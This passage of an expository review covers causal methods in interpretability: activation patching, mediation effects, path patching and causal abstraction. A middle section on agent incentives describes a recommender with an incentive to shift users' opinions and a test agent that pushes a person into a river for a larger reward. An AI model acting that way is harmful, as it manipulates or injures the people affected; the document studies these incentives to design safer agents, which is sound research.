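- *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) replaces the activations from a run with written-out reasoning by random vectors. It then ranks the heads and patches the best ones together, exactly as in the real experiment.
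- *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), on an image model, asks how much of an effect would follow from any disturbance of the same size at the same place.
- *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two controls. One is a random direction with the typical statistics of the network's activations. For the other, the researchers shuffle the labels in the data and repeat the entire fitting procedure.

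In the last of these papers, shuffled labels were the stricter test and the one that separated real effects from artefacts. This makes sense because shuffling the labels tests whether the procedure would find an effect even when there is none, while a random direction shows only that not every direction moves the output.

### Uncertainty over prompts

Repeating a patching experiment on the same pair of prompts gives the same score, so the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. Suppose half the prompts follow the D-M-Y equations and the other half follow them without the interaction term. Noising M then gives a score of 4 on the first half and 1 on the second. The average is 2.5, a score that no single prompt has, and a small sample could easily average 2 or 3.

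Méloux and colleagues studied how serious this is in practice, using three standard tasks and three models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To imitate drawing a new sample of prompts, they built 100 datasets by sampling with replacement from the original and ran the full circuit search on each. They also paraphrased prompts, varied the strength of the corruption, and changed settings such as whether to average the scores or take their median. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

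They found instability at every stage. Exact scores varied widely between prompts of the same kind, fast approximations added more noise, and the circuits changed under nearly every kind of variation. Because exact scores take so much computation, they calculated them only for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, so the evidence that the effects themselves vary, and not just the estimates, is narrower than the rest. They recommend resampling routinely and reporting each circuit's stability along with the circuit.

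Researchers also tend to watch results come in and stop sampling when they look convincing, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the results and whenever they stop. The paper again tests the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, restoring circuits of 3 to 13 heads in the corrupted run. The 13-head circuit recovered an estimated 97.2 per cent of the clean behaviour. Establishing with 95 per cent confidence that the true figure was at least 90 per cent took 102 samples with a method that exploits the low variation in the scores, and 1,875 with a simpler method that allows for the worst case.

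The 3-head circuit recovered 96.4 per cent and needed only 110 samples to pass the same threshold. These statistics support the claim that either circuit restores most of the behaviour, which is much weaker than the claim that either one is the mechanism. Asiaee states that a certified score holds only for the chosen measure and set of interventions.

### Picking the best of many components

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. A researcher who patches all of them and reports the highest score will usually overestimate that head's effect, because the highest score tends to be partly due to chance. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. If the 144 scores followed a bell curve, six or seven heads would pass that test even if none had a special role in the task. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment, the detected heads all belonged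 to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, but a researcher studying a new task has no known circuit to check against.

The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of components. The basic formula in Asiaee's paper, which applies to a sample size fixed in advance, gives 738 prompt pairs for estimating one head's average score to within 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence. Doing so for all 144 heads at once takes only 1,732 pairs, or about 250,000 patched runs, which is feasible for a model this small.

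Another approach is to repeat the selection in the control. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) looked for the one feature, among many learned from a model's activations, that best separated two groups of texts. The largest difference was 31.55. It then shuffled the group labels 200 times and recorded the largest difference across all features each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, and none reached 31.55. The same test would work for the best of 144 heads. One can also choose the head on one set of prompts and measure it on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends holding out whole families of prompts for testing.

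More data does not help if the experiment cannot distinguish between two explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which components A and B both copy the input, and the output is on if either is on. A circuit with only A reproduces the network's behaviour on every ordinary input, and so does a circuit with only B. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 rules out the circuit with only B, because the output comes on. It is obvious which intervention to try in this example, but it usually isn't in a large network.

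### What an incentive analyst has to learn

An incentive analyst will recognise the -1 in the noising experiment as Y(1, M(0)). The analyst no longer has to worry about leaving arrows out of the causal graph, because the network's architecture supplies the graph. Each intervention is exact and takes only one run of the network.

Analysts who move from incentive analysis to patching have the most to relearn about zero results. A diagram's negative results hold whatever the equations are, but a patching score of zero holds only for the prompts, measure, replacement value and patching direction used. In the example of A and B, noising A gives zero even though A can produce the output. Analysts used to treating "no effect" as the safest kind of conclusion should treat it here as one of the weakest, at least until patches in the other direction and on other prompts also give zero.

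The rest is experimental design and statistics, which a course on causal diagrams barely covers. Before building their tool, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who used a related technique that shows a model's provisional next-token prediction at each layer. Of the ten who finished, nine found signs of something interesting in prompts they had written themselves. They had far more trouble turning a single prompt into an experiment that supported a general conclusion. One student produced more prompt variants than they could look through. The workshop was small and did not involve patching, but an incentive analyst who can already compute Y(1, M(0)) is likely to have the same trouble.

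## The indirect effect that both methods compute

The value Y(1, M(0)) = -1 has come up in both fields. In incentive analysis, it showed that the agent has a control incentive on M, and in activation patching, it was the result of putting the corrupted M into the clean run. The two calculations give the same number because they apply the same definition.

### One definition in two notations

According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy,

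E[U(X(d))] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the agent's total utility, X(d) is the value X would have had under decision d, and E is the average over everything the agent cannot observe when it decides.

A researcher who noises a component C of a network computes

Y(clean) - Y(clean, C(corrupted))

In both formulas, one setting stays in place, a single variable takes the value it would have had under another setting, and the rest of the system reacts. They match term by term:

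| | Incentive analysis | Activation patching (noising) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | the decision | the prompt |
| Setting that stays in place | the decision an optimal policy makes | the clean prompt |
| Setting that supplies the mediator's value | another decision, d | the corrupted prompt |
| Mediator | a variable in the world | a component |
| Outcome | utility | an output measure, such as a logit difference |

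In D-M-Y, the optimal decision is D = 1, so both calculations compare Y(1, M(1)) = 3 with Y(1, M(0)) = -1. The analyst concludes that there is an incentive because the two values differ, and the interpretability researcher reports the difference, 4, as M's score.

Everitt and colleagues connect their definition to Pearl themselves. They write that a control incentive corresponds to a natural indirect effect from the decision to the utility through X, at every optimal policy. This may look wrong at first, because Pearl's indirect effect of D on Y came out earlier as 1, not 4. But that calculation took D = 0 as the reference. For an agent that chooses D = 1, the reference is D = 1 and the change is to D = 0, so Pearl's formula gives

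Y(1, M(0)) - Y(1, M(1)) = -1 - 3 = -4

This is the patching score with its sign reversed, so Everitt and colleagues are right, provided the reference is the agent's optimal decision. Pearl also proves that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, here 3 = -1 - (-4).

The control incentive therefore matches noising, not denoising. The difference matters for the logic gates described earlier. If M still equals D, but Y is 1 only if D and M are both 1, the agent has a control incentive on M that denoising would miss.

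Now let Y be 1 if either D or M is 1. Denoising finds an effect, but the agent has no control incentive on M, since D = 1 is enough by itself. If a designer then removes the direct link from D to Y, the agent can reach its goal only through M, and the incentive appears. An analyst who uses the equations to rule out an incentive should therefore recalculate after every change to the system. The analyst could have seen from the diagram alone that an incentive was possible, because it contains a path from D through M to Y.

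### Rewarding an agent for one path only

The same calculation works for paths. To define a path-specific effect, Pearl selects the arrows that may transmit a change in the cause. For every other arrow, the equation at its head receives the value the variable at its tail would have had under the reference setting. For example, a firm might ask what a decision would earn if a competitor never learned of it. The competitor behaves as it would have without the decision, while everything else responds to the decision. Selecting only the arrow from D to Y, with D = 0 as the reference, gives the natural direct effect, -1.

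Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use this quantity to train agents. They are concerned with "delicate state", meaning parts of the environment, such as users' political views, for which it is hard to write a good reward and which deliberate influence could easily damage. They prefer to remove the agent's reason to influence users' opinions rather than specify which opinions users ought to hold. To do this, they score each action with the delicate state held at the value it would have had under a default action.

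Suppose M is delicate and the default is D = 0. Then M stays at 0 and the agent's score is

-D + 0 + 3 × D × 0 = -D

D = 1 now scores -1 and D = 0 scores 0, so the agent switches to D = 0. It has no control incentive on M, because no path leads from its decision through M to the new score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* defines intention in a way that requires the same kind of path, so the agent does not intend to change M either.

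The default matters a great deal. With D = 1 as the default, M stays at 1 and the score becomes 2D + 1. This also removes the control incentive, but the agent still chooses D = 1. If M = 1 means that the user's opinions have shifted, the designer has scored the agent as though they had shifted, whether or not they did.

Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to set the default value:

- Simulate how the delicate state would develop under a policy the designer trusts. They consider this the most principled option, but it requires a good simulator.
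- Write down a rule for how the delicate state tends to develop.
- Keep the delicate state at its current value, which is reasonable if it changes little.

Whichever option the designer chooses, the value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns. The click predictor that Everitt and colleagues proposed for the content recommender uses the third option, since it scores posts against a frozen model of the user's preferences.

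In one of their experiments, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent trained with the person's position as delicate state takes the long way and earns 1, but if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short way. This sometimes happened when the agent had a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, and its average reward was 1.43.

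The other experiment simulates a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Across 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences. They caused little loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, which strengthens the preference, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They know of no general way to prove that a system is stable.

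The path-specific score can also be impossible to measure. Suppose an action makes a user more loyal to the platform, and loyalty later affects both clicks and opinions. The score requires loyalty to have its actual value where it affects clicks and its default value where it affects opinions, but no experiment on real users can give one variable two values at once. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) states the general result, proved by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, that the effect is generally not identifiable if the cause influences some variable along a selected path and that variable influences the outcome along both a selected path and a blocked one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore compute their objective in simulation or approximate it.

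### Patching one path only

Transformers contain many such variables. For example, the vector that enters a layer affects the output both through that layer's heads and by passing directly to later layers. Researchers can still measure each path's effect because they can compute part of the network twice with different inputs.

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) rewrite a network's computation so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. They can then feed one prompt into some paths and another prompt into the rest. They show that the result is a version of Pearl's path-specific effect for systems without randomness.

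The D-M-Y graph has two paths from D to Y, one direct and one through M. Feeding 1 into the direct link and 0 into the path through M gives Y = -1 + 0 + 0 = -1. The corrupted run gives Y = 0, so patching the direct link alone has an effect of -1. The agent also received a score of -1 for D = 1 when M was delicate and D = 0 was the default.

This is also the same run as noising M, since both set D to 1 in the equation for Y and M to its value under D = 0. The two methods differ only in which run they use for comparison. Comparing the -1 with the corrupted run gives the direct effect of D, and comparing it with the clean run gives the indirect effect of 4 through M.

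Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), where they traced the John-and-Mary behaviour in GPT-2 small. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they changed its activation, froze the other heads at their original values, and recomputed the MLPs, which process each position separately. An effect that passed through an MLP therefore still counted as direct. An effect is direct only relative to the variables the researcher holds fixed, just as an arrow in an influence diagram is direct only relative to the diagram's other nodes.

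Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use path patching mainly to test explanations. The researcher names the paths that matter, keeps the original input on those, and feeds a counterfactual input into all the others. If the explanation is right, the output should not change. The score is

1 - (average change in the output) / (average total effect)

For D-M-Y, let D = 1 be the original input and D = 0 the counterfactual. The total effect is 3, and a claim's score is 1 minus the ratio of the change in output to the total effect. Testing the claim that only the path through M matters gives Y(0, M(1)) = 1, a change of 2 from the original output, so the claim scores 33 per cent. Testing the claim that only the direct link matters gives Y = -1, a change of 4, so that claim scores -33 per cent, which is worse than the 0 scored by the claim that neither path matters.

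They applied the test to an accepted explanation of how small transformers continue a repeated sequence, such as completing "N" with "athan" when "Nathan" has appeared earlier in the text. In a model with two layers of attention heads, the simplest version of the explanation scored only 28.2 per cent. They found where it failed and added the missing paths, which eventually raised the score to 73.5 per cent. One head both continued repeated sequences and made recently used words more likely in general.

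A high score does not mean that the list of paths is complete. If several identical components determine the output by majority vote, any set of paths that includes a majority of them scores 100 per cent, even though it leaves out the remaining components, which also affect the output.

The reference input determines what the method can find, as the agent's default action does. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", and the model gave a numerical continuation an average probability of 88.1 per cent. Adding noise to the input of either of two heads lowered this to 82.5 or 83.9 per cent. Replacing the number with a different one instead left it at 88.0 or 88.3 per cent. They suggest that these heads help the model recognise that the last word was a number, which a comparison between two numbers cannot reveal. Using another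 number as the reference is therefore useful for excluding heads that are irrelevant to the number's size, but only if the researcher knows that this reference excludes them.

### The part that belongs to D and M together

The direct effect of -1 and the indirect effect of 1 fall short of the total effect by 3, because neither includes the interaction term 3DM. Isolating the missing 3 takes all four rows of the table for D-M-Y:

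Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0)) = 3 + 1 - 1 + 0 = 3

This is the interaction effect, and it accounts for the whole gap between M's noising score of 4 and its denoising score of 1. It also explains why the agent chooses D = 1, because without the term 3DM the agent would get 0 from either decision.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study this effect in transformers. They use the name "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that includes the interaction, as does *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019). Pearl uses the same name for the quantity without it, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect. A reader who moves between the two literatures has to go by the formula:

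| Formula | Value | Pearl's name | Name in Vaidvanathan and colleagues | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0)) | 4 | indirect effect of the change from 1 to 0, sign reversed | natural indirect effect | noising; control incentive at D = 1 |
| Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0)) | 1 | natural indirect effect | pure indirect effect | denoising |
| Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0)) | -1 | natural direct effect | pure direct effect | path patching of the direct link; path-specific objective |
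| first row minus second row | 3 | none | mediated interaction | gap between noising and denoising |

They prove that the size of the interaction depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component's activation, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later layers' response curves between the runs. In D-M-Y these quantities are 1, 1 and 3, and the interaction is their product, 3. If M moved only half as far, the interaction would be 1.5. If the later layers responded linearly, it would be zero.

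Similar prompts should therefore produce little interaction. To check this, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by noising and by denoising, and computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on a task whose prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the John-and-Mary task, it was 0.919 when they swapped the names, but 0.509 when the corrupted prompt contained three names, none repeated. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, the correlation on this last version was only 0.15. In that case, a list of the most important heads depends mostly on whether the researcher noised or denoised.

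They then examined the 26 heads of the John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, where the corrupted prompt in each pair had no repeated name. The scores below are changes in the logit difference, with each head's rank among all 144 heads in brackets.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | copies the right name | 2.575 (1st) | -2.281 | 0.294 (12th) |
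| Layer 9, head 6 | copies the right name | 1.085 (2nd) | -1.558 | -0.473 (142nd) |
| Layer 8, head 6 | steers the copying heads away from the repeated name | -0.021 (133rd) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1st) |
| Layer 5, head 5 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19th) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2nd) |
| Layer 10, head 7 | works against the right name | -1.614 (144th) | 0.365 | -1.249 (144th) |

A researcher who only denoised would rank the first two heads highest and miss the third. One who only noised would do the reverse, and might conclude that the second head harms the task. This pattern is consistent with the heads' roles. A copying head can supply the right name by itself, so restoring it has a large effect, but in the clean run other heads do much of the same work. The heads that handle the repeated name can help only when the prompt contains a repetition and other heads use their output.

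The results only partly support reading a head's role from the sign of its interaction, with a negative sign taken to mean that the head has a substitute. Wang and colleagues had found backup heads that take over when the copying heads are disabled. Four of these behave much like copying heads, and all four have negative interactions. But for three of them, disabling the copying heads changed their effect by no more than 0.02. The effect of a different backup head, whose own interaction was only -0.07, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. A researcher still has to patch heads in groups to find out which ones stand in for which.

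Groups of components can also interact, so that their separate effects don't add up to their joint effect. Replacing all 26 circuit heads with their corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and replacing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 together lowered it by only 3.68, less than replacing the circuit alone. The other heads therefore help when the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted. The joint effect can also be larger than the sum. In a task about which year comes later, replacing the outputs of two of the small position-by-position networks had effects of 0.374 and 0.517 separately, and 1.107 together.

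These findings also matter for a common benchmark that tests methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, so that the right answer is available. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs and found that the interaction was zero for every component in 99 of them, so a method that ranks components correctly on this benchmark may still fail on a trained model.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues overstate their case when they write that interaction has been present in every activation patching study. They themselves prove that a study that only denoises measures an effect without it. Their figures for individual heads also come from one small model and one task, and the noising and denoising rankings nearly agree when the corrupted prompts only swap the names. They are more convincing when they recommend measuring the interaction and treating it as information about how a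 component depends on the rest of the model. A researcher who has already noised a single component can do this with one more patched run per pair of prompts, in which the component is denoised.

### Where the two uses part

An incentive analyst applies the shared formula at an optimal policy, while an interpretability researcher applies it to whichever prompt produces the behaviour under study. The same patching score can therefore occur with different incentives. If M = D still holds but the last equation becomes Y = -5D + 4DM, then at D = 1, Y is -1, and switching M to 0 lowers it to -5. Noising M gives a score of 4, as before. But the agent now does best with D = 0, where Y is 0 whatever M is, so it has no control incentive on M. A large effect on a utility is evidence of an incentive only if the agent would choose to be in the situation where the effect was measured.

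If one optimal policy gains nothing through M, there is no control incentive on M, even if another optimal policy relies on M heavily. The result of a patching experiment, by contrast, does not depend on whether other equally good networks work differently.

An incentive analyst needs to know only whether the difference is zero. This standard is of little use in a large network, where almost any patch changes the output slightly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that requiring exactly no change meant either counting nearly every component as important or severely restricting the inputs. Interpretability researchers therefore estimate the size of an effect from a sample of prompts and decide how much of it they can ignore. In the John-and-Mary experiment, for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score across prompts exceeded the absolute value of its mean.

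Averages also need different treatment in the two fields. Suppose that shifting a user's opinions gains the recommender four clicks from half its users and loses it four from the other half, and that it cannot tell the two groups apart. The average difference is zero, so an analyst can correctly report that the recommender has no control incentive on opinions. If it learns to tell the groups apart, it has an incentive to shift opinions in the first group and leave them alone in the second. A network component that raises the logit difference by 4 on half the prompts and lowers it by 4 on the other half also averages zero, but it clearly affects the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the size of the change on each prompt before averaging. They let positive and negative changes cancel only on purpose, for instance by mixing questions about which animal is bigger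 with questions about which is smaller, so that a general preference for common words drops out.

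## Choosing the variables: drawn diagrams and causal abstraction of networks

M must be chosen before an indirect effect can be calculated. An incentive analyst starts with meaningful variables, such as the user's opinions, and has to justify the links between them, whereas an interpretability researcher gets the links from the network's code and has to find the meaningful variables. The code doesn't show whether any of the network's numbers represents a partial sum, a person's name or anything else we have a word for.

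Incentive analysts and interpretability researchers both work with simplified causal models. *Causal Abstraction* breaks simplification down into three operations: leaving variables out, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Incentive analysts do all three informally. "The user's opinions" merges thousands of separate views into one variable, and M = 1 merges every way those views might have shifted into one value. If the analyst carelessly merges opinions with loyalty to the platform, the diagram may admit a control incentive on the merged variable without showing whether it concerns opinions at all. The analyst usually has no more detailed model of the user to check the merge against. Interpretability researchers can test a simplification by experiment, because the network itself serves as the more detailed model.

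### Testing a proposed variable

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that takes three numbers and outputs their sum. A person might add the first two numbers and then the third. To find out whether the network does the same, a researcher goes through these steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as a simple causal model. Here it is S = x + y, followed by output = S + z.
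2. Propose which activations play the part of S, for example the vector at one position in one layer.
3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source, and patch the proposed activation from the run on the source into the run on the base. This is an interchange intervention.
4. Do the same in the simple model, by setting S to the value it has for the source, and compare the two outputs.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The share of pairs on which the outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

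In one example, the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). Without an intervention, the base gives 6. The source's partial sum is 4 + 5 = 9, so the simple model predicts 9 + 3 = 12 after the swap. If the network also outputs 12, the pair counts as a match.

This standard is stricter than that of ordinary activation patching, which measures how much the output changes. Here the output must match the value the simple model predicts, so an output of 11 would be a mismatch even though the change is sizeable.

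A single 12 is weak evidence, because each number in this source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base. Swapping in any two of the three therefore gives 12. The source (2, 4, 7) works better, since its numbers exceed the base's by 1, 2 and 4, and every combination then leads to a different output:

| What the swapped activation carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
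|---|---|---|
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 8 |
| z | 9 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

If the outputs match on all pairs, Geiger, Lu and colleagues conclude that the activation encodes x + y and that the later layers use it as the simple model uses S. A probe could support only the first claim, because it can find information that the network never uses.

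A perfect score is possible even if the network has not yet added x and y. Suppose the activation stores x and y separately, and a later layer adds all three numbers. Swapping the activation still replaces x and y but not z, so the output is again 12. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher can try to swap x by itself. This should work if x and y are still separate and fail if the network has already added them.

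A mismatch counts against only one pairing of a variable with an activation, because the variable may be somewhere else or the network may solve the task in another way. Mismatches are most useful when the same search succeeds on another network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues compared two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The one based on BERT scored 88 per cent on a hard test set, and an older recurrent design scored 46 per cent. Their simple model of the task was a tree of logical relations between matching phrases. Using interchange interventions, they found part of that tree in the BERT network and none of it in the recurrent one.

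### When no single neuron matches

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also carries something else. Two neurons are enough to show the problem. Let

a = S + 2z

b = 2S - z

output = (3a + b) / 5

The network always correctly outputs S + z. For the base (1, 2, 3), a is 9 and b is 3. For the source (4, 5, 6), a is 21 and b is 12. Swapping S alone would give 12, but swapping a alone gives 13.2 and swapping b alone gives 7.8, so neither neuron corresponds to S.

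S corresponds to a direction in the plane of the two activations, because it equals (a + 2b) / 5. To alter S without changing z, the researcher changes a and b in the proportion 1 to 2. The source differs from the base by (12, 9), and the component of that difference along (1, 2) is (6, 12). Adding this component to the base gives a = 15 and b = 15, and the output is 12.

In a real network the researcher does not know the direction in advance, so distributed alignment search finds it by training. The network's weights stay frozen while an optimiser adjusts a rotation of the activation space, so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates and rotating back produces the simple model's output as often as possible. The researcher then measures accuracy on pairs not used in training. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses the method to study how large models choose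 pronouns, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts.

The search can fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry digit in four-digit addition, in two checkpoints of a language model. A swap trained on 1,024 pairs of problems and tested on 64 others produced the predicted answer on one of the 64 (1.6 per cent) in one checkpoint and eight (12.5 per cent) in the other. This search did not find a carry digit that could be swapped at the layer and position it selected, but the models may still have one.

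### Scores between success and failure

Most scores fall in the middle and are hard to interpret. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a hypothesis that passes 70 per cent of interchange interventions is mostly right or completely misleading.

They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, x, y and z, and searched each of its 12 layers for seven quantities: the three numbers, the three partial sums and the total. They allowed 256 directions for each quantity. Up to layer 4, each number could be swapped by itself, so the network had not yet merged them. By layer 11, only the total could be swapped. The scores changed gradually between these layers. The sum x + y scored higher than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has access to x, but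 not z, when it reaches y.

The total scored perfectly in every layer, including the early ones, where the network had not yet added any numbers. As before, a layer that held the numbers separately passed the test for their total. If the researcher swaps enough of the layer, a model that treats the whole calculation as one step fits any network that gets the answers right, but doesn't explain how the network gets them.

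Pîslar and colleagues respond to partial scores by letting different inputs follow different simple models. They record which pairs of inputs pass the test for each model. They then pick the largest group of inputs they can find on which some model reaches a chosen accuracy, set that group aside, and repeat. Leftover inputs go to the one-step model that explains nothing, so a combined hypothesis is stronger when fewer inputs are left over.

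A second task, evaluating short Boolean expressions, had 64 possible inputs. When the researchers required perfect accuracy, single models covered half the inputs or fewer, while one combination covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. When they required only 80 per cent accuracy, combining models brought no gain, because the single models already covered all the inputs.

This is less misleading than reporting an average of 70 per cent, since it separates the inputs on which the hypothesis holds from the rest. But the method forms its groups from the test results, so the inputs in a group may have nothing in common that a person could describe. A researcher who finds that x + y works for 600 of 1,000 inputs still has to explain why it works for those inputs and not the others.

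### Maps that make any algorithm fit

A rotation is a simple change of variables, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows complicated ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if researchers may use any reversible map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. The proof relies on assumptions they consider reasonable, mainly that no layer loses any information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

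Roughly, the proof works because each input produces a distinct activation, so a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table. The map identifies the base and source inputs from their activations, then inserts whatever activation makes the network produce the algorithm's answer. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network does little more than turn activations into outputs.

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so they also tested whether training could find one. The first task was to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With rotations, the accuracy for the natural step-by-step algorithm fell sharply in the third layer of a small trained network. Earlier work had taken this drop as evidence of where the network keeps its intermediate results. The drop disappeared with non-linear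 maps. The most complicated maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on a network with random weights, which could not do the task.

The second task was the John-and-Mary one, tested on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent on untrained models of every size. They could also fit the algorithm to the two smallest models after training, although neither ever learned the task.

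The maps' accuracy fell to a low level when the researchers tested them on names that had not appeared in training. This suggests that the maps had fit particular names rather than a variable that the network uses for all names. Testing on new names, numbers or sentence types is therefore an easy way to catch some of these false fits. It is also a reason not to conclude from the theorem that causal abstraction can never tell networks apart.

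Most researchers respond by limiting the maps. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear maps, on the grounds that success with a non-linear one shows less. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes in advance which activations to keep and compares those directly, without training a map.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of allowed maps, so a claim that leaves out the class is incomplete. They point out that philosophers long ago met the same difficulty with an early view that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links the states of the two. Critics showed that such mappings are too easy to find. For the equality task, Geiger and others had found no match among sets of neurons, but they did find one once they allowed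 a rotation.

Whether linear maps are the right class depends on how networks store information. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that nobody had yet found a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map, though there are examples in small recurrent networks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear storage is stronger than this suggests. However, they found that in the largest Pythia model, accuracy with linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complicated maps scored almost perfectly from the start. This supports using linear maps, but they add that they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument, and that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, they say, researchers face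 a trade-off between complexity and accuracy that nobody knows how to settle.

### Linear maps can mislead too

A small change to the two-neuron network shows this. Let a = S + z and b = S - z, and let the output copy a. The network has now added all three numbers by this layer, and nothing later in the network uses b.

For the base, a is 6 and b is 0. For the source, a is 15 and b is 3. The difference is (9, 3), and its component along (1, 1) is (6, 6). Swapping that component gives a = 12, so the output is 12, as the step-by-step model predicts. The output also matches the prediction for every other pair. A researcher who relied on the score alone would report that the network holds x + y at this layer and adds z afterwards.

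The report correctly predicts every swap along that direction, and one can rewrite the layer in terms of S and z without losing anything. But b does nothing when the network runs normally, so half of the definition of the "partial sum" depends on a neuron that could be deleted without changing any answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a circuit with the same oddity. It computes its answer in one step, but a change of variables turns it into a circuit that takes two. They ask whether one would really want to say that the original circuit implements the two-step algorithm, and they treat the answer as depending on which maps one allows.

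*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more striking example. It starts with a language model that correctly matches "key" with "is" and "keys" with "are", and adds one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron connects to nothing later in the model, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet a linear map can join this neuron to the direction that controls singular and plural verbs. Swapping the joined direction then makes the subject's gender appear to determine whether the verb is "is" or "are", although the model doesn't use gender to choose the verb.

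They call this a parasite feature. Trained linear maps, only slightly more flexible than rotations, picked out such features in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Their definition requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model, though they concede that it is hard to say exactly what this means in a deep network. In the two-neuron case, a simple check is to swap b alone, which has no effect.

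In an earlier dispute over a similar point, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can work through a pathway that is dormant when the network runs normally. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using such pathways isn't a fault in itself, since the resulting explanation still lets a researcher predict and control the model. That defence is fair if the purpose is prediction and control, but poor if the purpose is to find out whether the model relies on a user's gender when nobody is intervening.

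### Several explanations that pass the same tests

So far the danger has been that a wrong explanation passes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) set out to count how many explanations pass. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough to search exhaustively for explanations.

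Researchers started with only two algorithms and looked for ways to place them in a network. Both fitted, and together they had 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. When the researchers started from the network instead, they found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR on their own. Each could be read consistently as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one reading. Preferring the sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

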